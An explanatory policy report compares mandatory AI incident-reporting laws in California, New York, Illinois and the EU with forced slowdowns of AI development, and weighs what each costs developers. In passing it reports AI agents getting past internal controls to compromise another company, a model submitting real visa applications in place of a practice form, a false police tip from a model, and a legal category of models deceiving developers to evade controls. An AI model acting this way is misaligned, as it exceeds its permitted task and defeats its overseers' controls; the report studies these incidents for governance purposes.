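# Mandatory AI incident reporting and forced slowdowns: what each costs developers

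## What reporting laws and slowdowns require of an AI company

Mandatory incident reporting requires a company by law to tell a public authority, by a deadline, about certain events involving its AI systems. The authority need not make the report public. A forced slowdown is any government limit on the pace of AI work, from a few weeks' wait before a release to a complete stop to training. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed reporting laws. Slowdowns remain mostly proposals, apart from a government order in June 2026 that took two models offline. Both affect the same few companies, those that train the most capable general-purpose models, so it makes sense to compare the two.

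The American reporting laws grew out of what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the California law, calls an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. California made companies hand over evidence first so that later rules could build on it, and New York and Illinois copied much of the design. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had got past internal controls and compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer, reports that US lawmakers have been debating stronger controls since then.

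### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or behaved in a way that could have caused it. If no harm resulted, the incident is a near miss. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that fits this definition of a near miss. An Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the real State Department website. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

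US federal guidance of October 2026 classifies events differently. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of that but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Hoefer points out that the visa applications look like a full incident under this wording, even though they hurt no one.

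The three American states use a much narrower category, the critical safety incident, and define it in almost identical words. It covers four things:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or their alteration or theft, where death or injury results;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event;
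- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can cover a near miss. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, concluded that as of November 30, 2026, no case of an AI agent breaking out had clearly met the states' reporting threshold. So when American companies disclosed such cases in 2026, state law probably had not required them to. Their experience is evidence about disclosure in general, but only indirect evidence about a legal duty to disclose.

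### Who must report, to whom and by when

The table's terms for the three US states come from the laws themselves. California's are from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy held in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation. New York's are from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois's are from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU's terms come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI, and from the European Commission's *Article 101*, the AI Act's provision on fines.

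| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
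| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Act: "without undue delay"; Code: 2 to 15 days by type of harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

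All three states also require a faster report when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer then has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The state laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Every frontier developer must report, but the fines in the table apply only to large ones, so a company that meets the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold faces no fine under these statutes if it fails to report.

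The reporting deadlines also run from different moments. California's runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to form "a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has happened, and New York's deadline runs either from that point or from when the developer firmly determines that one has happened. A company that wants to finish investigating before it reports can often do so within California's 15 days. In the other two states it will usually have to report first and investigate afterwards, though all three states allow an amended report.

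None of the deadlines starts when the event happens. Hoefer recounts a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, the department heard in early October, and the police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before any statutory deadline of this type would have started, even if the event had qualified for reporting.

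The EU row combines a binding law with a voluntary document. The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. Those deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply. A company that declines to sign may show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. They have ten days to report a death, and fifteen to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. The time runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's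 involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough.

The scope of the EU reporting duty is unsettled. According to Fischer and Presta, the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes a cyberattack by a model that injures nobody and does no serious damage to property. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches count. Signatories to the Code have promised to report such breaches within five days, however a court might later interpret the Act.

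Suppose a company that sells the same model everywhere learns on a Monday morning in 2027 that the model has probably escaped its control and caused a death. If the danger continues, the company must tell someone with the power to act by Tuesday. It must report to New York and to two offices in Illinois by Thursday morning, to the EU's AI Office within ten days if it has signed the Code, and to California within fifteen days. Each state may eventually accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, but New York would still require a copy, and Illinois will accept only a federal regime that includes independent audits.

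A state filing needs much less detail than a report under the Code. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident was connected with the company's internal use of a model. A report under the Code must describe the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the company's response, with a root-cause analysis to follow. The company must also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident that takes six months to resolve would produce about eight reports.

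The penalties also differ widely. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, California's maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, and the percentage falls as revenue grows. The maximum European fine rises with turnover. At €10 billion it is €300 million, roughly a hundred times what New York or Illinois can impose for a repeat violation.

### The federal position in the United States

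Fischer and Presta found at the end of November 2026 that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts. Older laws cover some cases. Securities and Exchange Commission rules require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice to people whose personal data has leaked. Merken and Scarcella point out that a company that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it if there was no data breach, investor impact or consumer harm. Unlike reports under the state AI laws, disclosures under the securities rule are public. The rule does not apply to private companies, but it applies once a company lists on a stock market, and Anthropic filed to do so in October 2026.

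Two federal initiatives arrived in the autumn. On September 29 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

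1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Reports under it go to the company's own board, so it adds no duty to tell the government anything.

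The second initiative used stronger language. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, told AI companies to disclose incidents with their models "immediately" and to repair any harm without delay. Hoefer reports that the task force then assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day three federal agencies published the guidance that defines control incidents, which also sets up channels for sharing near misses and is also voluntary. No reporting statute backs the task force's demand, so a company that kept quiet would face no fine for silence alone, even though "immediately" sounds stricter than 72 hours. It would still face some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that mislead consumers by concealing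 known dangers.

### What a slowdown requires

Under a reporting law, a company can keep training and selling its models. A forced slowdown restricts training or sales, and it can take four forms.

A *pause* temporarily stops all training or development of models above a certain level of capability. The company can usually keep selling its existing models, but it must idle its research computers or use them for other work. *Pacing* lets development continue but limits how fast capabilities may advance, so a regulator needs an agreed way to measure the advance. A *release delay* makes a company wait to sell a finished model it has already paid to develop, perhaps because a government wants to test it first. A *withdrawal order* takes a released model out of use, so customers who depend on it lose access.

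The law separates reporting from slowdowns less cleanly than these definitions do. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by recalling models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The authority that collects the reports is therefore part of a body that can also order a withdrawal. New York and Illinois go a small step in the same direction by barring a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the law's running costs. This resembles a license, but the penalty for going without one is $1,000 a day plus the money owed. A full year of fines would come to $365,000, which is negligible for a company of that size.

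### The kinds of cost

Six kinds of cost come up in arguments about these measures.

*Paperwork and detection* covers staff time, monitoring, record-keeping, fees and audits. Every covered company pays much of this whether or not it ever has an incident. Large frontier developers must regularly send all three states summaries of the risks from their internal use of their own models, by default every three months. They will also pay proportional shares of the cost of the New York and Illinois offices that run the laws, and those shares could be sizable because so few companies qualify. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to build or update a detection process that can meet the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines. Some developers may have had little in place to update. In a November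 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although OpenAI told it of internal response plans for safety incidents.

*Reputational cost* is the value a company loses because customers, investors, staff or partners trust it less, excluding fines and damages. Part of that loss comes from the incident and would have followed anyway once outsiders found out. The rest, called the disclosure effect, occurs because a report made the incident known, and only this part is a cost of the reporting law.

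*Litigation* means lawsuits, settlements and prosecutions. New York and Illinois say their laws create no private right to sue, but they leave existing rights to sue untouched. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, and Hoefer notes that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. *Exposure of secrets* is the loss of valuable technical information through a report, an inspection or a leak. The three states reduce this risk by exempting incident reports from public-records requests, but agencies may still pass reports to one another.

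*Lost or delayed revenue* is money the company never earns, or earns later, because a restriction blocks or delays sales of a model. *Lost competitive position* means that rivals pull ahead in capability, customers or talent, and the company does not catch up when the restriction ends. This loss is harder to measure than lost revenue and may last longer.

| Cost | Reporting duty | Pause or pacing | Release delay | Withdrawal order |
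|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and detection | Yes, with or without an incident | Proof of compliance | Testing and review | Work to get the order lifted |
| Reputation | If the report makes the incident known | Little, if the rule covers everyone | If one company alone must wait | Likely, since customers see the model go |
| Litigation | The report may serve as evidence | Disputes over the rule or over idle computing contracts | Disputes over the decision | Claims by customers who lose service |
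| Exposure of secrets | If the report leaks or circulates | If inspectors check training | If reviewers examine the model | If the company must open the model to scrutiny |
| Lost or delayed revenue | Only through lost trust | From future models | From one new model, while the delay lasts | From existing sales, at once |
| Lost competitive position | Slight, unless trust or secrets are lost | If rivals elsewhere keep going | If rivals release first | If customers switch and stay away |

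These entries list the effects each measure can have but not their size, which depends heavily on who else the measure binds. In a worldwide pause, every developer would lose time and money, but their ranking would stay roughly the same. If only one country paused, its companies could lose their lead. The effects of a reporting duty also depend on whether anyone outside the government learns of the report, because a company's customers and investors can't react to a report they don't know about.

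Three questions need answers. Does mandatory reporting harm a developer's reputation more than the incident alone would? How does the total burden of reporting compare with that of a forced slowdown? Do these burdens fall only on developers whose systems caused harm, or on every company the law covers?

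## The case that mandatory reporting would harm developers

Critics of reporting laws mostly accept that governments should hear about catastrophes, but they object to a wide or vague duty to report and worry about how others might use the reports. In 2025, a nonprofit called the Future Society proposed a national database of AI incidents. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that such mandates can "backfire" and produce information of little use. He added that reporting could lead to litigation, and he preferred a "more focused approach on critical incidents" involving specific capabilities, which is fairly close to the approach the state laws take.

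Industry associations raised related objections while California was writing SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes their letters at length in two analyses, both titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for hearings in July and September. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, warned in July of "legal and reputational risks associated with even speculative harms", but it was referring to the safety reports that developers must publish with each new model, which are separate from incident reports. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) criticized incident reporting directly. It called the triggers vague and the 15-day deadline inflexible, and said that developers could not feasibly report on incidents in systems they did not control. CalChamber had made a similar complaint about SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in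 2024.

In June 2025, the trade association NetChoice asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. Hedger (2025), writing for NetChoice in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, argued that the bill would expose developers to "massive liability" for other people's actions. In a letter the same month, the AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, predicted a "reporting and compliance bureaucracy" that would distract companies from work on the risks themselves. The governor later proposed replacing the bill's text with a near copy of California's law, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), so the letters are better evidence of what the industry fears than of what New York now requires.

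Each of these critics makes part of a longer argument, which in full has five premises:

1. Reports, or news of them, reach the public.
2. Readers cannot tell a minor event from a grave one, so they treat the number of reports as a measure of guilt.
3. Plaintiffs and competitors use the reports against the company.
4. A company that looks harder for incidents finds and reports more of them, so it looks worse than a careless one.
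5. Companies therefore look less hard, or classify events so narrowly that few of them count.

If all five are true, a reporting law harms the most careful developers the most, and the government may learn less than it did before. Companies would change their behavior if they expected damage to their reputations, even if none occurred.

### How a confidential report could become a public score

Despite the exemption from public-records requests, the California Chamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet warned in September 2025 that criminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the summaries that companies regularly send to the Office of Emergency Services about risks from internal use of models. The same office receives the incident reports, so the concern applies to them too.

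Some information will also be released lawfully, because from 2027 the office must give the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. Anonymity offers less protection in an industry with so few companies, since a reader who already knows that one developer had problems that year may guess whose incident it was. To show that disclosure is a serious risk, critics would need evidence of how often confidential reports under similar laws have leaked or readers have identified the company involved.

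Critics expect readers to misjudge incident reports, and existing public databases show why. Volunteers and researchers compile these databases mostly from news stories. The Federation of American Scientists, which supports a national incident database, describes them as more useful for holding developers publicly accountable than for government analysis. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two of them and found it difficult to judge an incident's severity from either. They also warned that people classify incidents and harms differently. In a sample from one database, a story about ChatGPT producing gibberish is one entry, as is a story about an image generator producing nonconsensual pornography of celebrities. In the other, Tesla had the most entries with 39, followed by Facebook with 36 and Google with 28. These counts do not account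 for how many people used each company's products.

Sean McGregor, who founded one of the databases, draws the opposite conclusion from the same problem. He told Bloomberg Government that without good official statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. He said travelers trust aviation because the government records accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. He proposes collecting more data and reporting it as a rate. For AI, someone would first have to choose a unit of use comparable to the mile, and developers would have to disclose how much their models are used.

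The fear that readers will mistake trivial events for grave ones is a weak objection to the current American state laws, because legislators deliberately narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. In July 2025, the California bill covered any unauthorized access to a model's weights, any loss of control that damaged property, and deception of the developer even if it did not raise catastrophic risk. The committee's September analysis lists the narrower categories among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The earlier wording would have come much closer to covering the Hugging Face breach.

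The fear is more reasonable for wider schemes, such as the EU Code's reports on cybersecurity breaches or the voluntary federal channels for near misses. Some advocates of disclosure share it. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) prioritize the quality of disclosures over their frequency and want companies to disclose only material incidents. The relevant evidence is about whether customers and investors respond to the number of reports or to their contents.

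### What plaintiffs and competitors could do with a report

A state filing must give the reasons an event qualifies, so a developer may have to state in writing that it lost control of its model and that somebody was hurt. Hedger objected to a similar requirement in the RAISE Act on constitutional grounds. He argued that requiring a company to describe how it reduces "the risk of critical harm" compels it to express an opinion about its own product, and he cited a federal appeals court's decision in an earlier NetChoice case.

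The deadline could make such a statement more damaging. The California coalition pointed out that a company may still not know all the facts after 15 days, and an amended report may not undo the first impression. If another company has modified the model, the original developer might also be associated with a failure it could not have prevented.

Thierer raised litigation only as a possibility. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025) explains the risk more fully, arguing that when private lawyers can profit from enforcing a law, they bring expensive cases over minor technical violations, including cases where nobody was harmed. But its criticism is of laws that let private parties sue over violations, and New York and Illinois say their AI laws create no such right. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports a longer-term warning from OpenAI, which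 told California lawmakers that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is the state's 1970 environmental review law, which looked simple when it passed but later led to long legal battles over construction.

Supporters of reporting think it can protect companies in court. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society told Bloomberg Government that companies being sued have to show they acted reasonably, and that taking part in a reporting system and acting on its lessons gives them documents to prove it. New York's law also offers some protection, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, because a company can qualify its liability by separating what it controlled from what third parties did. Thierer and Jeanmarie could both be right, since a report may help a company that dealt with a problem promptly and hurt one that ignored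 earlier warnings.

Court records could show which effect is larger, if they include cases where a mandatory report led to a lawsuit or a larger settlement. Much would depend on whether plaintiffs can get the reports. An exemption from public-records requests does not by itself prevent a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy.

The case for harm from competitors is weaker. Chamber of Progress said detailed publication would erode a developer's competitive edge, but it was again referring to published safety reports. An incident report is a short, plain statement to a state office and gives a rival little engineering to copy. A rival's sales staff could still use a leaked report to win customers, but evidence of that would have to come from customers who switched and said why.

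### The penalty for looking harder

Prominent supporters of mandatory reporting largely concede that openness makes a company look worse. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, want broader reporting laws than any American state has. Writing about the Hugging Face breach, they acknowledge that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The natural remedy is to require every developer to report, so that no company can lawfully protect its image by staying quiet. In remarks published by LawAI, the legal research institute where he works, Arnold later said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones.

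A uniform reporting duty removes the penalty for candor, but it still penalizes companies that detect more of their incidents. A company can report only what it finds, so its expected number of reports is its true number of incidents multiplied by the share it detects. Suppose developers A and B have the same number of customers and each has 40 incidents a year. If A's monitoring catches 75% of its incidents and B's catches 25%, A will report 30 and B will report 10.

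| Situation | Reports from A | Reports from B |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting is voluntary and only A discloses | 30 | 0 |
| Both must report everything they find | 30 | 10 |
| Both must report, and A halves its true number of incidents | 15 | 10 |
| Both must report, and B's monitoring becomes as good as A's | 30 | 30 |

In the second row, both companies fully comply with the law, yet a public count would make A look three times as dangerous as B. Even if A halved its incidents, it would still rank as the worse company. A would have to cut them by more than two-thirds, to 13 or fewer, for its expected count to fall below B's.

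For the same reason, a developer's record can look worse as the developer improves. If B triples its detection rate to 75% and uses what it learns to reduce its incidents from 40 to 24 in a year, its reports rise from 10 to 18. That is an 80% increase in reports, even though incidents fell by 40%.

Critical safety incidents under the state laws should be much rarer than this. With so few incidents, the main difference between companies is whether they appear on the list at all. Suppose each developer has exactly one incident in a year, with the same detection rates as before. The chance that only A reports is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, and the chance that only B reports is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. A is therefore nine times as likely as B to be the only company with a reported incident.

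How much detection distorts incident counts depends on which incidents a law covers. When a model causes a death, outsiders will often find out even if the developer wasn't looking, so detection rates should differ less between developers. These differences matter most for near misses and for cases where a model deceives its developer, which may leave no trace outside the company. The distortion would therefore be greater under the broader laws that Arnold and Llerena recommend than under the existing state laws.

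California's law does little to make detection more equal. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but the law sets no standard for how good the monitoring has to be. B could comply by publishing a thin plan and following it. Members of the public may also report incidents to the state, but this helps only when someone outside the company can see what happened. Evidence of each developer's actual detection rate is missing, though an auditor could estimate it by planting test incidents and counting how many the company's monitoring caught.

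### Looking less hard, or classifying narrowly

Arnold and Llerena also recognize that a badly designed duty to report can discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company has to report only what a risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum requirements for the assessment, the company has a reason to do it less rigorously or skip it. They recommend setting minimum requirements, and suggest letting companies anonymize and combine their reports so that nobody suffers for having found a problem. If this confidentiality holds, it could weaken the whole argument that mandatory reporting would harm developers.

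A company can also detect an event and decide that it doesn't qualify for reporting. In Arnold and Llerena's analysis of the Hugging Face breach, only the deception category could apply, and each of its conditions was open to dispute. OpenAI's agents may have deceived the company, or they may simply have used every available means to complete their task. The breach happened during an evaluation, though apparently not one designed to provoke an attack on a real company. Because the breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries, it was hard to show that it demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, but a developer more worried about its reputation could have decided in good faith not to.

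The vague terms that the associations complained about expose companies to fines for honest mistakes. The associations called California's $1 million maximum excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. But vague terms also make it easier to justify not reporting, and a company that fears bad publicity more than a fine will tend to read them narrowly.

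Anthropic, which supported SB 53, expected the law to have the opposite effect. It told the California legislature that without the law, competition could give developers growing incentives to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Both sides fear that companies will look less hard for incidents, but they disagree about whether a law makes this more or less likely. A fall in the number of reports wouldn't settle the disagreement, since it could mean fewer incidents or weaker monitoring. It would be better to compare each developer's spending on detection and its internal incident logs, including the events it decided not to report, from before and after the law took effect.

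## The case that reporting is cheap and a slowdown is not

Many supporters of mandatory reporting think it costs a company very little. Arnold and Llerena said so almost in passing when they called the state laws' threshold an "exceptionally high bar" for a "basic, low-cost reporting requirement". They did not compare that cost with the cost of a pause, so the comparison has to rest on how the two measures work.

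### What a report costs

A state filing is short, and the company will usually have most of the information already. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for a working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, notes that companies already produce much of the information that transparency rules would make them share. It also lists low cost as one of four benefits of a reporting system, because regulators can ask for more documents after a serious event than after a minor one, and because "reporting entities only experience a reporting cost when an adverse event occurs".

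The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "very light-touch". Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, used the same term in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), but he was describing the duty to write and follow a safety plan. Sponsors have an incentive to call their bills light, so support from companies that must comply is stronger evidence. Anthropic and Meta both welcomed SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Both can afford compliance costs that might strain a smaller company, but Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, argued that it applies only to a few well-resourced developers.

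Even a critic's estimates of compliance costs look modest. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. They are rough, and they cover a heavier bill than the one New York ended up with, one that included yearly outside audits and five years of record-keeping. At an assumed $500 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $1.4 million, roughly one day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Fees, lawsuits and lost trust would add to that.

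### Four differences from a slowdown

A company owes a report only after a defined event, whereas a pause or a pacing rule binds every company it covers from the day it takes effect. Under a pause, a developer with a clean record would have to stop training, as would one whose model had killed somebody. Withdrawal orders are an exception, because a government can apply one to a single company's models.

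Reporting also leaves the product on sale. By contrast, the Commerce Department restricted all access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 from June 12 to June 30, 2026, so customers lost the models for 18 days, according to *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The federal guidance of October 2026 makes this distinction a little less clear. Hoefer notes that under it, companies should strengthen their controls before the systems involved in an incident resume operation. That advice covers only training and testing, but a binding version would require a short halt after each serious incident.

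The third difference is how the cost behaves over time. In simple terms:

- yearly cost of reporting = S + n × r
- cost of a slowdown = d × T + P

Here S is the *standing cost*, which every covered company pays whether or not it has an incident, n is the number of incidents it reports, and r is the cost of each report. For the slowdown, d is the loss per day, T is the number of days, and P is whatever the company doesn't win back afterwards, such as customers or a technical advantage. Only the slowdown's cost grows with each day it lasts.

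If a withdrawal order cost the same company, with $500 million in revenue, a fifth of its sales, it would lose about $274,000 a day. With the standing cost of $1.4 million from above and one report that takes $200,000 of staff and lawyers' time, reporting would cost it $1.6 million for the year. The withdrawal order would cost more than that from the sixth day, even if P is zero. The numbers are invented, and lost sales overstate lost profit, but the example gives an idea of how short a halt has to be to cost no more than a year of reporting.

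The cost of reporting, r, does rise slowly with time, because the EU's Code of Practice requires regular updates. And a pause on training may cost a company almost nothing in the first weeks, because it can go on selling its existing models. Its daily loss grows later, once it would have released the new model.

One government can require reports without waiting for others. California did so in 2025, before New York and Illinois, and filing reports there does not put a company behind its rivals. A pause in one country lets developers elsewhere catch up, so its backers need other countries to join and a way to check that they comply. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, doubts that slowing the race is possible but sees a path to oversight that does not need the industry's permission. Shared rules would still make reporting cheaper. Bores told Tech Brew that fifty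 states with fifty permanent sets of rules would be a real problem, and that he would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years.

### The claim that the burden tracks harm

The first of these differences supports an argument about fairness. A developer with no incidents has nothing to report, so the burden of a reporting law falls on developers that caused harm, while a general slowdown burdens careful and careless developers alike. Bommasani and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that costs arise only when an adverse event occurs, but they were describing the cost of reporting and did not say that all the costs of a reporting law would be tied to harm.

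The fairness claim is that the reporting law costs a developer nothing in any period when its systems cause no harm, and that among developers whose systems do, it costs more for those that cause more harm.

That a company without incidents has nothing to report is true by definition. It does not follow that the burden tracks harm, which would require six further things:

1. Standing costs are zero or too small to matter. Otherwise a developer pays even in a year when nothing goes wrong.
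2. Companies have to report only harmful events. A law that also covers near misses puts a cost on developers that hurt nobody.
3. Developers detect and report their harmful incidents at similar rates. If they don't, the burden tracks how hard each company looks.
4. The company that reports is the company responsible. A developer may otherwise pay for what a customer did with its model.
5. Reporting a grave incident costs more than reporting a slight one, counting lost trust and lawsuits as well as staff time.
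6. There is no *spillover*, meaning a loss to companies that had no incident, caused by another company's incident. Customers who hear of one developer's failure must not turn away from the others.

The first condition is a problem even for the claim's supporters. Bommasani and colleagues say that companies must be equipped to monitor for reportable events to report them accurately, and a company has to pay for that monitoring before any incident occurs.

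It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that a reporting law puts a smaller share of its total cost on harmless developers than a general slowdown does. This could be true even if standing costs were substantial, provided that the rest of the burden fell mainly on companies with incidents. The weaker claim may be enough for choosing between the two policies on grounds of fairness, but telling a careful developer that the law will cost it nothing requires the exact claim and all six conditions.

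### Why cheap may not mean better

Critics can reply that r includes much more than staff time, because a report can also damage trust in a company and be used as evidence against it. If one report cost the company in the example $50 million in lost trust and settlements, the withdrawal order would have to last about six months to cost as much. But this calculation should include only losses that the report itself caused. Bommasani and colleagues think that common disclosure standards, with outsiders checking compliance, could even reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits.

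A harder objection is that reporting is cheap because developers have to report so little. Arnold and Llerena favor reporting, yet they list many questions about the Hugging Face breach that a brief state filing would probably leave open, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. They add that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society pays for reporting and gets little of the benefit.

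The breach also exposed gaps in who has to report at all. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a think tank on AI governance, notes that California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The brief recommends, among other things, that governments:

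- extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- try out safe harbors, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
- make developers plan fixes, then check that they carry them out.

Most of these changes would make reporting more useful but also more expensive. Preserving data and preparing for investigators would add to developers' fixed costs, and covering near misses would increase the number of reports. The low cost of today's state filings is therefore poor evidence of what developers would pay under a system that would have given governments much information about the Hugging Face breach. Such a system could still cost far less than a long halt, but its supporters would have to show that separately.

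Arnold and Llerena think good design can limit the extra cost. They would let companies report many events periodically and, if reporting quickly would interfere with containing an incident, send a simple notice first and the details later. They would also require short reports for many kinds of event and detailed reports only for the most serious.

Mandatory reporting also costs governments money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency CISA will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory cyber incident reports, although they think the benefits are probably far larger. That program covers much more than a handful of AI developers, so the estimate suggests that broad schemes can be expensive but is little guide to the cost of the state laws. They also warn that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as some evidence on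 the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines suggests.

The two measures also differ in timing. A report comes after something has gone wrong, while a slowdown is meant to allow more time before the next event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for the information in reports, such as preventing a repeat, finding new risks, checking whether safeguards work and pricing insurance. Reports may be enough if the danger is a series of moderate accidents with causes that engineers can fix. But even an inexpensive report would come too late if the danger is a single catastrophe that nobody could reverse.

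People who have studied the same incidents disagree about which danger is more pressing. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic on faulty test environments. He thinks years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them, and suggests that Congress could plausibly set up a reporting regime. If he is right, slowing development would be an expensive way to fix a problem that already has a known solution. The legislators who sponsored the three state reporting laws are much more pessimistic.

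### The case for doing both

On September 3, 2026, five of those legislators called on AI companies to slow down together. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they said that coordinated efforts to pace development are "likely the only mechanisms" able to prevent a catastrophe. They asked the companies to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately, let third parties verify it, and hold to it until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability.

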